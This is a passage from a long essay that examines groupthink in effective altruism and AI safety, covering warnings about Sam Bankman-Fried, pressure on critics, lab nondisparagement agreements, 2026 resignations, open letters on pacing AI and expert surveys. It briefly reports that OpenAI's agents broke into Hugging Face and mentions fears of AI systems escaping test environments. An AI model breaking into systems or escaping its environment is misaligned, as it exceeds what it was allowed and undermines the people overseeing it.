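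TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, describes how quickly Alameda Research fell apart. One engineer said the staff did not know how much money the firm had. In April 2018 the other four managers called Bankman-Fried into a conference room, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He stayed, and they left with about half of the 30 employees.

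Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran FTX's Future Fund. The complaints were that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had broken a promise to share ownership of the firm and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. TIME's sources said the leaders played these down as typical startup squabbles or as one person's word against another's. Nobody warned of theft, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the managers had left.

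MacAskill (2024) gave his side in *Personal reflections on FTX*, thirteen months after TIME's article. He wrote that he heard about the quarrel only afterwards, whereas TIME's sources said some of the warnings came in the weeks before the confrontation. The people who left had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and always eager to double down, and they had expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX became enormously successful, MacAskill concluded that these critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

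MacAskill had other reasons to think so. The main investor involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda and had told him there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 some of the former critics advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. Soon after the collapse, one of Bankman-Fried's bitterest former colleagues told MacAskill that they were as surprised as anyone and had started trading on FTX too.

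MacAskill's reasoning applies to only half of the complaint. The people who left had said that Alameda would fail and, according to TIME, that its founder lied. Alameda's success disproved the first claim but had little bearing on the second, since a dishonest founder can run a profitable company. MacAskill's list of what he heard includes complaints about management and risk but none about honesty, and a reader of his post asked him to explain the difference. *We need an independent investigation*, a July 2024 review of the public record, notes that he does not seem to have denied hearing ethical complaints.

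The people involved remember the quarrel differently. Some readers believed the managers had left because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. A participant checked the meeting agenda and found nothing like that on it, but did not want to call the quarrel a benign management dispute either.

### Who kept quiet about Bankman-Fried

TIME's article also contains accounts of pressure. One person who had warned others said Bankman-Fried replied, "I could destroy you", and that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him. Another early employee said nothing, because people could lose jobs at effective altruist organizations for speaking against a man so close to MacAskill. An engineer, Naia Bouscal, recalled that MacAskill "basically threatened Tara" on the phone in late 2018. MacAskill did not remember threatening anyone and recalled the argument being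 about something else. He asked the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former employee who lost a lot by joining Alameda gives a different account of Bankman-Fried. The employee says Bankman-Fried let them tell recruits why they should not join, and that their severance agreement did not forbid criticism. They had left before signing any papers for a share of the company, but Alameda paid them for it anyway. Bankman-Fried may have treated other people differently, but the report of the threat rests on one unnamed person's word.

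Some people kept quiet because they thought they had been wrong. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that, six months earlier, they would have called Bankman-Fried miserable to work under but not obviously worse than other successful businessmen. They had expected Alameda to collapse, but it had made billions, so they "had just conceded epistemic defeat on this issue." Even without fear or loyalty, an honest person who tries to learn from a failed prediction can go too far and also discard a sound judgment of character.

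A commenter on MacAskill's post had newer information. In November 2021 they had put the yearly risk that FTX's customers would lose money at 10%, mainly because of hacks and bad investments, and by the following March they had halved that estimate. They also knew of worries that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens. They told one person all of this, but that person later remembered little of it. Their attempts to talk to others failed because people were busy, uninterested or afraid to share sensitive information. The commenter thought most of these doubts might never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

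A group can lose information in this way without any mindguard. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a donor is a crook, and five people each notice a different sign that is twice as common among crooks as among honest donors. Each of them should raise the estimate to only about 10%, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs were independent and the five compared notes, the odds would rise from 1 to 19 to 32 to 19, or about 63%. If all five signs stem from the 2018 quarrel, though, comparing notes would add very little.

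### The message of July 2022

Four months before the collapse, someone did warn a group of leaders together, in a private Slack channel for senior effective altruists. *Insider EA content* reproduces the messages from a New Yorker article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus. A member of the channel reported hearing from a government official who was investigating someone for a crime and had found that the person helped run effective altruism. The member made clear that this was Bankman-Fried and warned that his reputation might get "much, much worse".

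Another participant told Lewis-Kraus that the messages drew almost no response beyond a few thanks. MacAskill did not recall seeing them. Nobody held anything back, but the sender had called the matter a public-relations risk and assumed that the people working on public relations were handling it, and each reader could assume the same.

Responsibility was just as unclear elsewhere. Someone who took concerns to the community health team, which mostly handled disputes between people, found it understaffed. Another commenter doubted that any organization outside FTX would have considered it its job to spend $60,000 investigating the donor. In 2021, after an earlier embarrassment over a cryptocurrency billionaire, the Centre for Effective Altruism had announced checks on its donors, but outsiders do not know how it applied them to Bankman-Fried. According to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group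 debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, the Centre's trustees considered allegations against him in 2018 and took no action.

Some effective altruists were angrier about the leak than about the lack of response. One wrote that passing private messages to a journalist destroys trust, and that members would now speak less honestly with one another. Another asked whether it would also have been wrong to leak the news that Bankman-Fried was misusing customers' money. The first replied that whistleblowers should go to the authorities, and only about serious wrongdoing. That rule is reasonable for crimes, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that leaders are ignoring a warning.

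### Lawyers after the collapse

MacAskill wanted to explain himself publicly and had a blog post ready by March 2023, but his charity, Effective Ventures, had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The investigators thought his post might influence other witnesses and, as he remembered it, said they might resign if he published it. He waited until April 2024, seventeen months after FTX collapsed.

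Mintz found no evidence that the charity's leaders had known of the fraud, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki. The people calling for an inquiry wanted to know which leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's conduct and what they had done about them. Few had suspected that the leaders knew of the fraud. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the charity's board because she thought that leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried anyway and shown no interest in reform. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, she described the inquiry as narrow and mostly about legal exposure, and added that the charity had kept most of the results private.

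The lawyers limited what the leaders could tell others but kept nothing from the leaders themselves, so they were not mindguards. Their advice was probably sound for each client. Ordinary members, who supply the movement's staff and much of its reputation, had to piece the story together from journalists and forum comments. By July 2024 no leader had publicly discussed the Slack warning except to deny having seen it.

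### "Democratising Risk"

An attempt to block criticism is easier to see in the case of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). Carla Zoe Cremer, who had earlier criticized the movement's talk of "value-alignment", and Luke Kemp argued that the methods for studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. They wanted the field to consider a wider range of values and to think harder about the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe.

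Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that "Democratising Risk" was the most emotionally draining paper she and Luke Kemp had ever worked on. It went through 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair chose because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers argued respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders who held the views the paper criticized. Senior scholars warned them privately that they might never get effective altruist funding again. Several people thanked them for the paper but asked not to be named.

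This is the movement's closest match to Janis's mindguards. Some reviewers tried to hold back Cremer and Kemp's criticism, hoping to spare the funders. The reviewers seem to have appointed themselves, like Robert Kennedy at the birthday party. But Kennedy knew what his brother had decided, whereas the reviewers were guessing at what the funders would mind. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the reviewers' fears were justified either. If enough people make the same guess, even a funder who welcomes criticism could hear very little of it.

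Cremer and Kemp also thought that reviewers demanded far more evidence for their claims than for orthodox ideas. Their example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which the field had adopted with hardly any peer-reviewed research behind it. Most authors find their reviewers too strict, and some of these reviewers may have thought the argument weak, but neither explains why anyone would bring up the funders.

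The reviewers did not stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing the paper under their own names. MacAskill, one of the best-known people in effective altruism, replied publicly that their experience pained him and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of the movement and of longtermism. This was nearly the opposite of what the reviewers had feared. His offer does not show how grant committees treat critics, but it makes it less likely that the fear came from anything he had said.

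### Anonymous critics and their funders

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. They said they had reached most of their criticisms separately and were surprised to find, when they talked privately, that others agreed. They stayed anonymous because they depended on short-term grants or were applying for money, and they thought signing could end their careers.

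They distinguished between shallow and deep criticism, and in their experience the movement was very open to technical corrections but not to criticism of its basic methods or prominent people. They pointed to a pseudonymous entry in a 2022 criticism contest that had warned against relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It won nothing. A related comment gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and its author deleted it after many readers voted it down.

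The comment, deleted a few months before FTX collapsed, is a good example of group pressure because nobody ordered its removal. Each voter may have thought it unfair or badly argued, but together their votes showed its author and other readers that such comments about the movement's largest new donor would meet with disapproval.

When asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the group answered that there are few because the authors never publish it. That may be true, but there would also be few examples if there were no fear, so the lack of them doesn't support either side. Testimony is better evidence. Ten people said they were afraid, and others had told Cremer and Kemp the same.

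A researcher can have this fear even if no funder is vindictive. Suppose she thinks any funder is 10% likely to hold a criticism against its author. With one possible funder, publishing carries a 10% risk of losing all her funding. With three independent funders, the risk that all of them refuse her is 0.1%, but if the three are friends and discuss the criticism, it may be close to 10% again. "Doing EA Better" described the movement's grantmakers as socially close and similar in background, which would mean that having several funders protects critics less than it seems to.

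Coefficient Giving dominates the philanthropic funding of AI safety, and as Open Philanthropy it also dominated the funding of the organizations that built the wider movement. In 2023 about 80% of the Centre for Effective Altruism's budget came from the Open Philanthropy team responsible for catastrophic risks, according to a participant in the discussion of *We need an independent investigation*. Another participant thought that funders saw themselves as answerable to their own managers, not to the movement, and that there was no other serious source of money for an inquiry into what had gone wrong. A third doubted that investigating the main funder would be useful, since nobody could do much about the results.

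None of this shows that Open Philanthropy ever punished a critic. But applicants may hesitate to criticize a dominant funder even if it sincerely says it values disagreement, as several funders in the movement have.

### Ideas too dangerous to publish

People in AI safety have another reason for silence, similar to one Kennedy's cabinet had. Some true information is dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen or a technique that makes AI systems more capable before anyone can control them. Nick Bostrom named the risks from such information "information hazards" in 2011, and many people in the field think that a researcher who finds one should consult others before publishing it.

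The best argument for this norm is that the more people decide independently, the more likely it is that at least one will get it wrong. Suppose ten researchers discover the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse and recommended a "principle of conformity", meaning that people in this position should be reluctant to act when others in the same position would not.

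The argument for a principle of conformity is sound for decisions that one person can take on everyone's behalf and nobody can reverse, such as publishing a recipe for a pathogen. It does not apply to telling colleagues that their plan is bad, because they can reject the objection and carry on. Saying too little is the more likely error in that case, since a group can overlook a flaw that nobody mentions.

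A researcher who thinks a lab's safeguards are weak may be unable to prove it without showing how to get around them. If the argument stays secret, outsiders cannot check it, and the people who declare something too dangerous to discuss often have a stake in the result. Cremer complained that the movement classed far too much as hazardous. One compromise is to publish the conclusion and show the method only to trusted reviewers, but this works only if some of them are independent.

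Anthropic's decision to show its complete Risk Reports to fewer employees reduces the number of people who know enough to object. It does not make anyone a mindguard, because the company's leaders can still read the reports.

### Agreements not to criticize

Companies can also use money to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or even mention the agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known that people's shares were at risk. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

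Weeks later, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, confirmed that some of its severance agreements had included such promises and said that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

This is plainly pressure, but it differs from what Janis had in mind, because a contract that puts a person's savings at risk is a threat. It also applies to people who have already left the group. Its worst effect may be on the evidence, since when the agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is contented or silenced.

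### The resignations of 2026

Several people inside the labs spoke openly in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and posted seven messages on X. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026) reports that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days. Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

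Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

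In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On November 24, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

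Whether resigning in order to speak is evidence of self-censorship depends on what happened first. If Coxon had raised his objections internally and his managers had dismissed them or made his life difficult, his departure would be evidence of pressure. If he had felt unable to raise them, it would be evidence of self-censorship that ended when he left. But he said that researchers at the labs see the dangers clearly and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. On that account, he left because he disagreed with his colleagues' conclusion, not because they were unaware of the dangers.

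Hubinger is the stronger counterexample because he had not resigned. Unlike the "domesticated" doubters around President Johnson, he took his doubts to a vast outside audience. But he did not clearly challenge the company's basic assumptions, since he defended its good faith and did not call for it to stop building. Coxon, who did challenge them, had already left. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) drew a similar contrast from Dario Amodei's response. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Agreeing with a critic can be a way of domesticating him, but it can also be sincere.

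Resignations also change the group that remains. If a team of 100 has 20 doubters, and believers replace ten of them, the share of doubters falls from 20% to 10% without anyone changing their mind or keeping quiet. The team will then agree more easily, and its leaders may conclude that they have answered the doubts. Bengio's advice that safety-minded staff should leave the labs has this drawback.

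### Doubts that reached the leaders

The evidence for pressure on dissenters is **partial**. The best evidence is the conduct of OpenAI's leaders, who drew up the exit agreements and separately tried to remove Helen Toner from the board after she published criticism of the company. A wish to protect the company explains both actions about as well as a wish for harmony does. OpenAI's leaders also don't represent the AI safety community well, since some of its members were the targets. The alleged threats over Alameda are either disputed or depend on one unnamed witness. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior researcher publicly agreed with a critic.

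Self-censorship is also **partial**. An early Alameda employee, a forecaster who doubted FTX and ten anonymous critics all said they had held something back. Such first-hand accounts are the best kind of evidence for a symptom that outsiders cannot see. But most of these people were not part of the groups that made the decisions, and they cited jobs, grants and the risks of sharing sensitive information rather than the inner reluctance that Schlesinger felt. None of the Future Fund's managers has described keeping a doubt to themselves in a meeting.

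The presence of mindguards is **not shown**. The reviewers who tried to stop "Democratising Risk" came closest to acting as mindguards, but they failed, and only the paper's authors have described what happened. At least some of the warnings about Bankman-Fried reached MacAskill and, by TIME's account, Beckstead, the two people best placed to act on them when the Future Fund began. They discounted these warnings, and others did not tell them the rest. However, a successful mindguard would leave few traces, and Mintz's investigators, who had the best chance of finding any, were mainly concerned with the charity's legal exposure.

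## Illusion of unanimity: open letters and joint statements

The illusion of unanimity is the false belief among a group's members that they all agree, and it grows when they take one another's silence for consent. Janis thought it was harmful because people who respect one another's opinions tend to assume that a unanimous view must be true. A member who believes his able colleagues have all examined and approved a plan sees little reason to examine it himself.

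A group can appear united in public without suffering from the illusion of unanimity. Cabinet ministers often argue in private and then defend the decision together. Voters may think the ministers all agreed, but the ministers know who objected. Similarly, a thousand names under an open letter may make the signers look more united than they are, but the signers show Janis's symptom only if they also overestimate their agreement.

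### Four texts and their signers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit them.

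The Institute lists 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signers. Marcus was a skeptic about language models, so the signers already had quite different worries.

People refused to sign for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter's demands were too weak, and Yann LeCun rejected its premise. The letter's first footnote cited the 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues as evidence of AI's risks. They responded that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm companies were already causing. In an online discussion, one reader declined to sign because he did not believe anyone could write adequate safety rules within six months. Another replied that "at least" six months could mean indefinitely.

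In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety avoided such arguments by publishing a single sentence of 22 words. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company could sign it without agreeing to stop anything. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signers. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction*, adds Dario Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, was absent.

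The Future of Life Institute made a far stronger demand in October 2025. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported developing it.

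More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter include Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The leaders of those companies did not sign. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post urging lab employees to support a ban, one reader refused to do so because they thought a ban was politically hopeless and governments would probably carry it out badly. The reader also did not think alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed.

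Lab employees wrote the fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

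The letter had 1,324 signers by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Few employees refused publicly, but most did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of publication, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing.

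A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks. The blogger who wrote *We Should Slow Down* (2026) was "categorically in favor" of the letter but was on vacation while it circulated. A 4% signing rate could mean that half the employees agreed with the letter and 8% of those signed, or that only 4% agreed and all of them signed. Reading the silence of the other 96% as either assent or dissent would be the mistake Janis described.

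### How loose wording attracts signatures

Each claim in a joint text gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose that 80% of the people invited accept any given claim, that accepting one claim has no bearing on accepting another, and that people sign only if they accept every claim. Then 80% will sign a text with one claim, 33% a text with five and 11% a text with ten. In practice the number of signers would fall more slowly, because people's beliefs tend to be correlated and many people sign texts they partly reject. Still, a drafter who wants many signatures has good reason to leave claims out.

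Short statements attract more signatures mainly because they usually commit signers to less. The 2025 statement has only 30 words, but its call for a ban was too strong for the heads of the labs. Some of them signed the July 2026 letter, which is several times longer, because it called only for preparations.

Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the July letter, thought its drafters had made three good choices. They separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, they wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and they did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. A person could therefore sign without believing that it was time to slow down or that AI might kill everyone.

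Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter but went through it clause by clause and found it evasive. His most useful objection was to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take these risks to mean AI systems that escape from test environments, while some signers meant systems that could replace humanity. He suggested asking for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed this would have been better, but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". He wrote that the letter's wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended the choice.

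Such ambiguity is defensible because people can want the same next step for different reasons. A government deciding whether to fund research on verifying a slowdown does not need the signers to agree on the probability of extinction. But it cannot learn from their agreement when to use the resulting tools.

### Four signers of the July letter

Drake Thomas of Anthropic thinks there is about a 40% chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse. He also expects a 30% chance of a future that has some good in it but falls far short of what a wiser civilization could have achieved. He added that these numbers were rough and changed from day to day. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes Thomas's list of uses for the extra time, which includes independent audits, governance for superintelligence and much better methods of understanding AI systems.

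Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI, also signed. He thinks that with "moderate prudence" things will probably go extremely well, though he does not take that prudence for granted. He wants a temporary slowdown that would leave AI advancing "much faster than even today's rate", and he says most of the signers he knows want the same.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the pace of AI development is dangerous yet, but he wants a way to slow down in case automated research makes it dangerous within the next couple of years.

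Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". He called it simple prudence to build the trust and mechanisms for such steps in advance.

All four could sign honestly, since each wants the tools to exist. They would probably disagree as soon as a government proposed using those tools. Carroll might support an indefinite ban that Ball would almost certainly oppose, and Hadfield could reasonably say that it was too early. Ball and Thomas might both accept a short delay, but Thomas would use it to reduce a risk that Ball thinks is much smaller than Thomas does.

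The four are not unusual. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on its first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 70 of whom had left comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's project "insane and suicidal". Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted because he distrusted governments with such a powerful technology. Another 267 signers, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may just have disliked publicity.

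### What signers of the pause letter believed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. Those who answered came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

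Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) found that almost none of the signers it covered had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was the wrong step. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

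The signers mainly wanted to get attention, some to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down and others to alert regulators or the public. Every signer thought that AI was developing too fast and that the free market alone could not be trusted to manage it, but they differed on what to do. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but wanted regulators to be able to examine how companies trained their models.

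Struckman and Kupiec stress that their sample was small and biased. Signatories who cared enough to give an interview may have more complicated views than those who only signed online. They also could not draw conclusions about people who agreed with the letter but did not sign it. But they had mostly approached the experts whose names gave the letter its credibility.

The interviews clearly show that the letter did not represent its signers' opinions very precisely, and several signers evidently knew this. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had weighed it up as a whole. Perilli doubted that any signer really expected a six-month pause, and the interviews largely supported his guess. Under an illusion of unanimity, he would have assumed that the others believed what they had signed.

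The organizers were not under this illusion either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter's official date, begins with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

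### Surveys of experts

Letters leave out anyone who disagrees, so surveys are a better guide to expert opinion. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15% of the researchers they reached took part, 2,778 in total. The team assigned many of the questions at random to see whether wording affected the answers.

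In one version of the question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

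Another version asked about the same catastrophe happening because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%. This is illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the specific description evidently made the danger easier to imagine. A third version limited the catastrophe to the next 100 years, and its median was again 5%.

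Wording affected the forecasts of progress even more. The combined answers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how unsettled these opinions were. AI has since advanced much faster than the later date suggests.

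The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Grace's team asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Many of them could have signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, since a person who puts the risk at 5% might well consider reducing it a global priority. But the survey provides no evidence that the field as a whole would have supported the pause letter.

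Surveys published in 2025 found similar divisions. The Pew Research Center reported that 56% of about 1,000 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. About as many worried that the government would regulate it too little, so optimism about AI went along with support for rules. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and about 70% opposed halting work on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. Signers of the superintelligence statement proposed a similar condition seven months later. Field's smaller survey, discussed earlier, also found two camps: one saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent people might be unable to control.

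None of these samples is ideal. Grace's respondents had published technical papers, Pew's experts came from many fields, and Field's sample was small. Most respondents also answered before the rapid progress of 2026. The responses show that an open letter from worried experts does not represent expert opinion in general. But few of the respondents belong to the AI safety community, so their disagreement does not show that the community is divided.

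### Who was misled

Outsiders sometimes read more into the July 2026 letter than its signers did. Axios wrote of a "chilling consensus" among the people building AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, as saying the letter revealed a "strong consensus". It also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Within weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the letter while demanding that Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pause AI development immediately.

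Some critics mistook the signers for a united lobby that wanted regulations to shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the other signers he knew were sincere. Even if they were, they could still disagree about nearly everything the statement left open.

At least one signer also seems to have read too much into the letter. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs saw that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". Hadfield and Ball had signed without thinking a slowdown was needed. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose" in slowing down together, although Sawyer had just warned that it could do more harm than good. Klingner's remark comes closest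 to an illusion of unanimity in the comments, but he was expressing a hope about the future and could read the other signers' reservations on the same page.

Other signers described the agreement more carefully. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said that the letter would help to establish common knowledge of a "possible need" for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. An open letter that establishes it can break an illusion of unanimity. If many employees at a lab are worried but each thinks that the rest are happy to race ahead, they will learn otherwise from a list of hundreds of their colleagues' names. The Center for AI Safety had given a similar reason for its one-sentence statement, which it hoped would make the gravest risks easier to discuss.

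People in the community also argue publicly about matters the letters leave open. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter of strict limits accused the post's author of attacking a straw man. The supporter said that nobody was proposing a temporary halt followed by the removal of all limits, and that the author had simply assumed international controls would fail. After the Hugging Face incident, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went much further than the July letter. He argued that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz disagreed, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

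The disagreements over timing are just as visible. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the July letter wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. Earlier that month, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". Mowshowitz thought Ball's optimism depended on not expecting the form of superintelligence that Mowshowitz feared.

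The companies that had endorsed the July letter were quarreling over regulation at the time. Willison describes a rival letter from Microsoft, dated four days earlier, that defended open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It eventually had 235 signers, including OpenAI, which signed late. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply that warned of misuse by authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on companies that train models on a competitor's output. Both companies supported the request for tools to slow down, but they disagreed about which models the public should have.

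The July letter did not prevent an open break within Anthropic either. Jacob Coxon, Amodei and Evan Hubinger all signed it, but six weeks later Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, another signer, who had said two days before that it was "absurd" to race ahead at all costs. Pachocki agreed with Coxon that the race was dangerous but remained OpenAI's chief scientist.

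The symptom is **not shown**. The signers of these letters did not make decisions together, and the evidence suggests that most of them knew how much they disagreed. Many explained their reservations publicly, and the organizers of the pause letter warned readers not to treat its text as everyone's opinion. Klingner's comment is a single, ambiguous exception. The illusion is more likely to have arisen among the people who drafted the July letter, because they had to settle on a text. But Soares guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the wording, which would usually mean they knew they disagreed.

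## Criticism contests and adversarial collaboration as remedies

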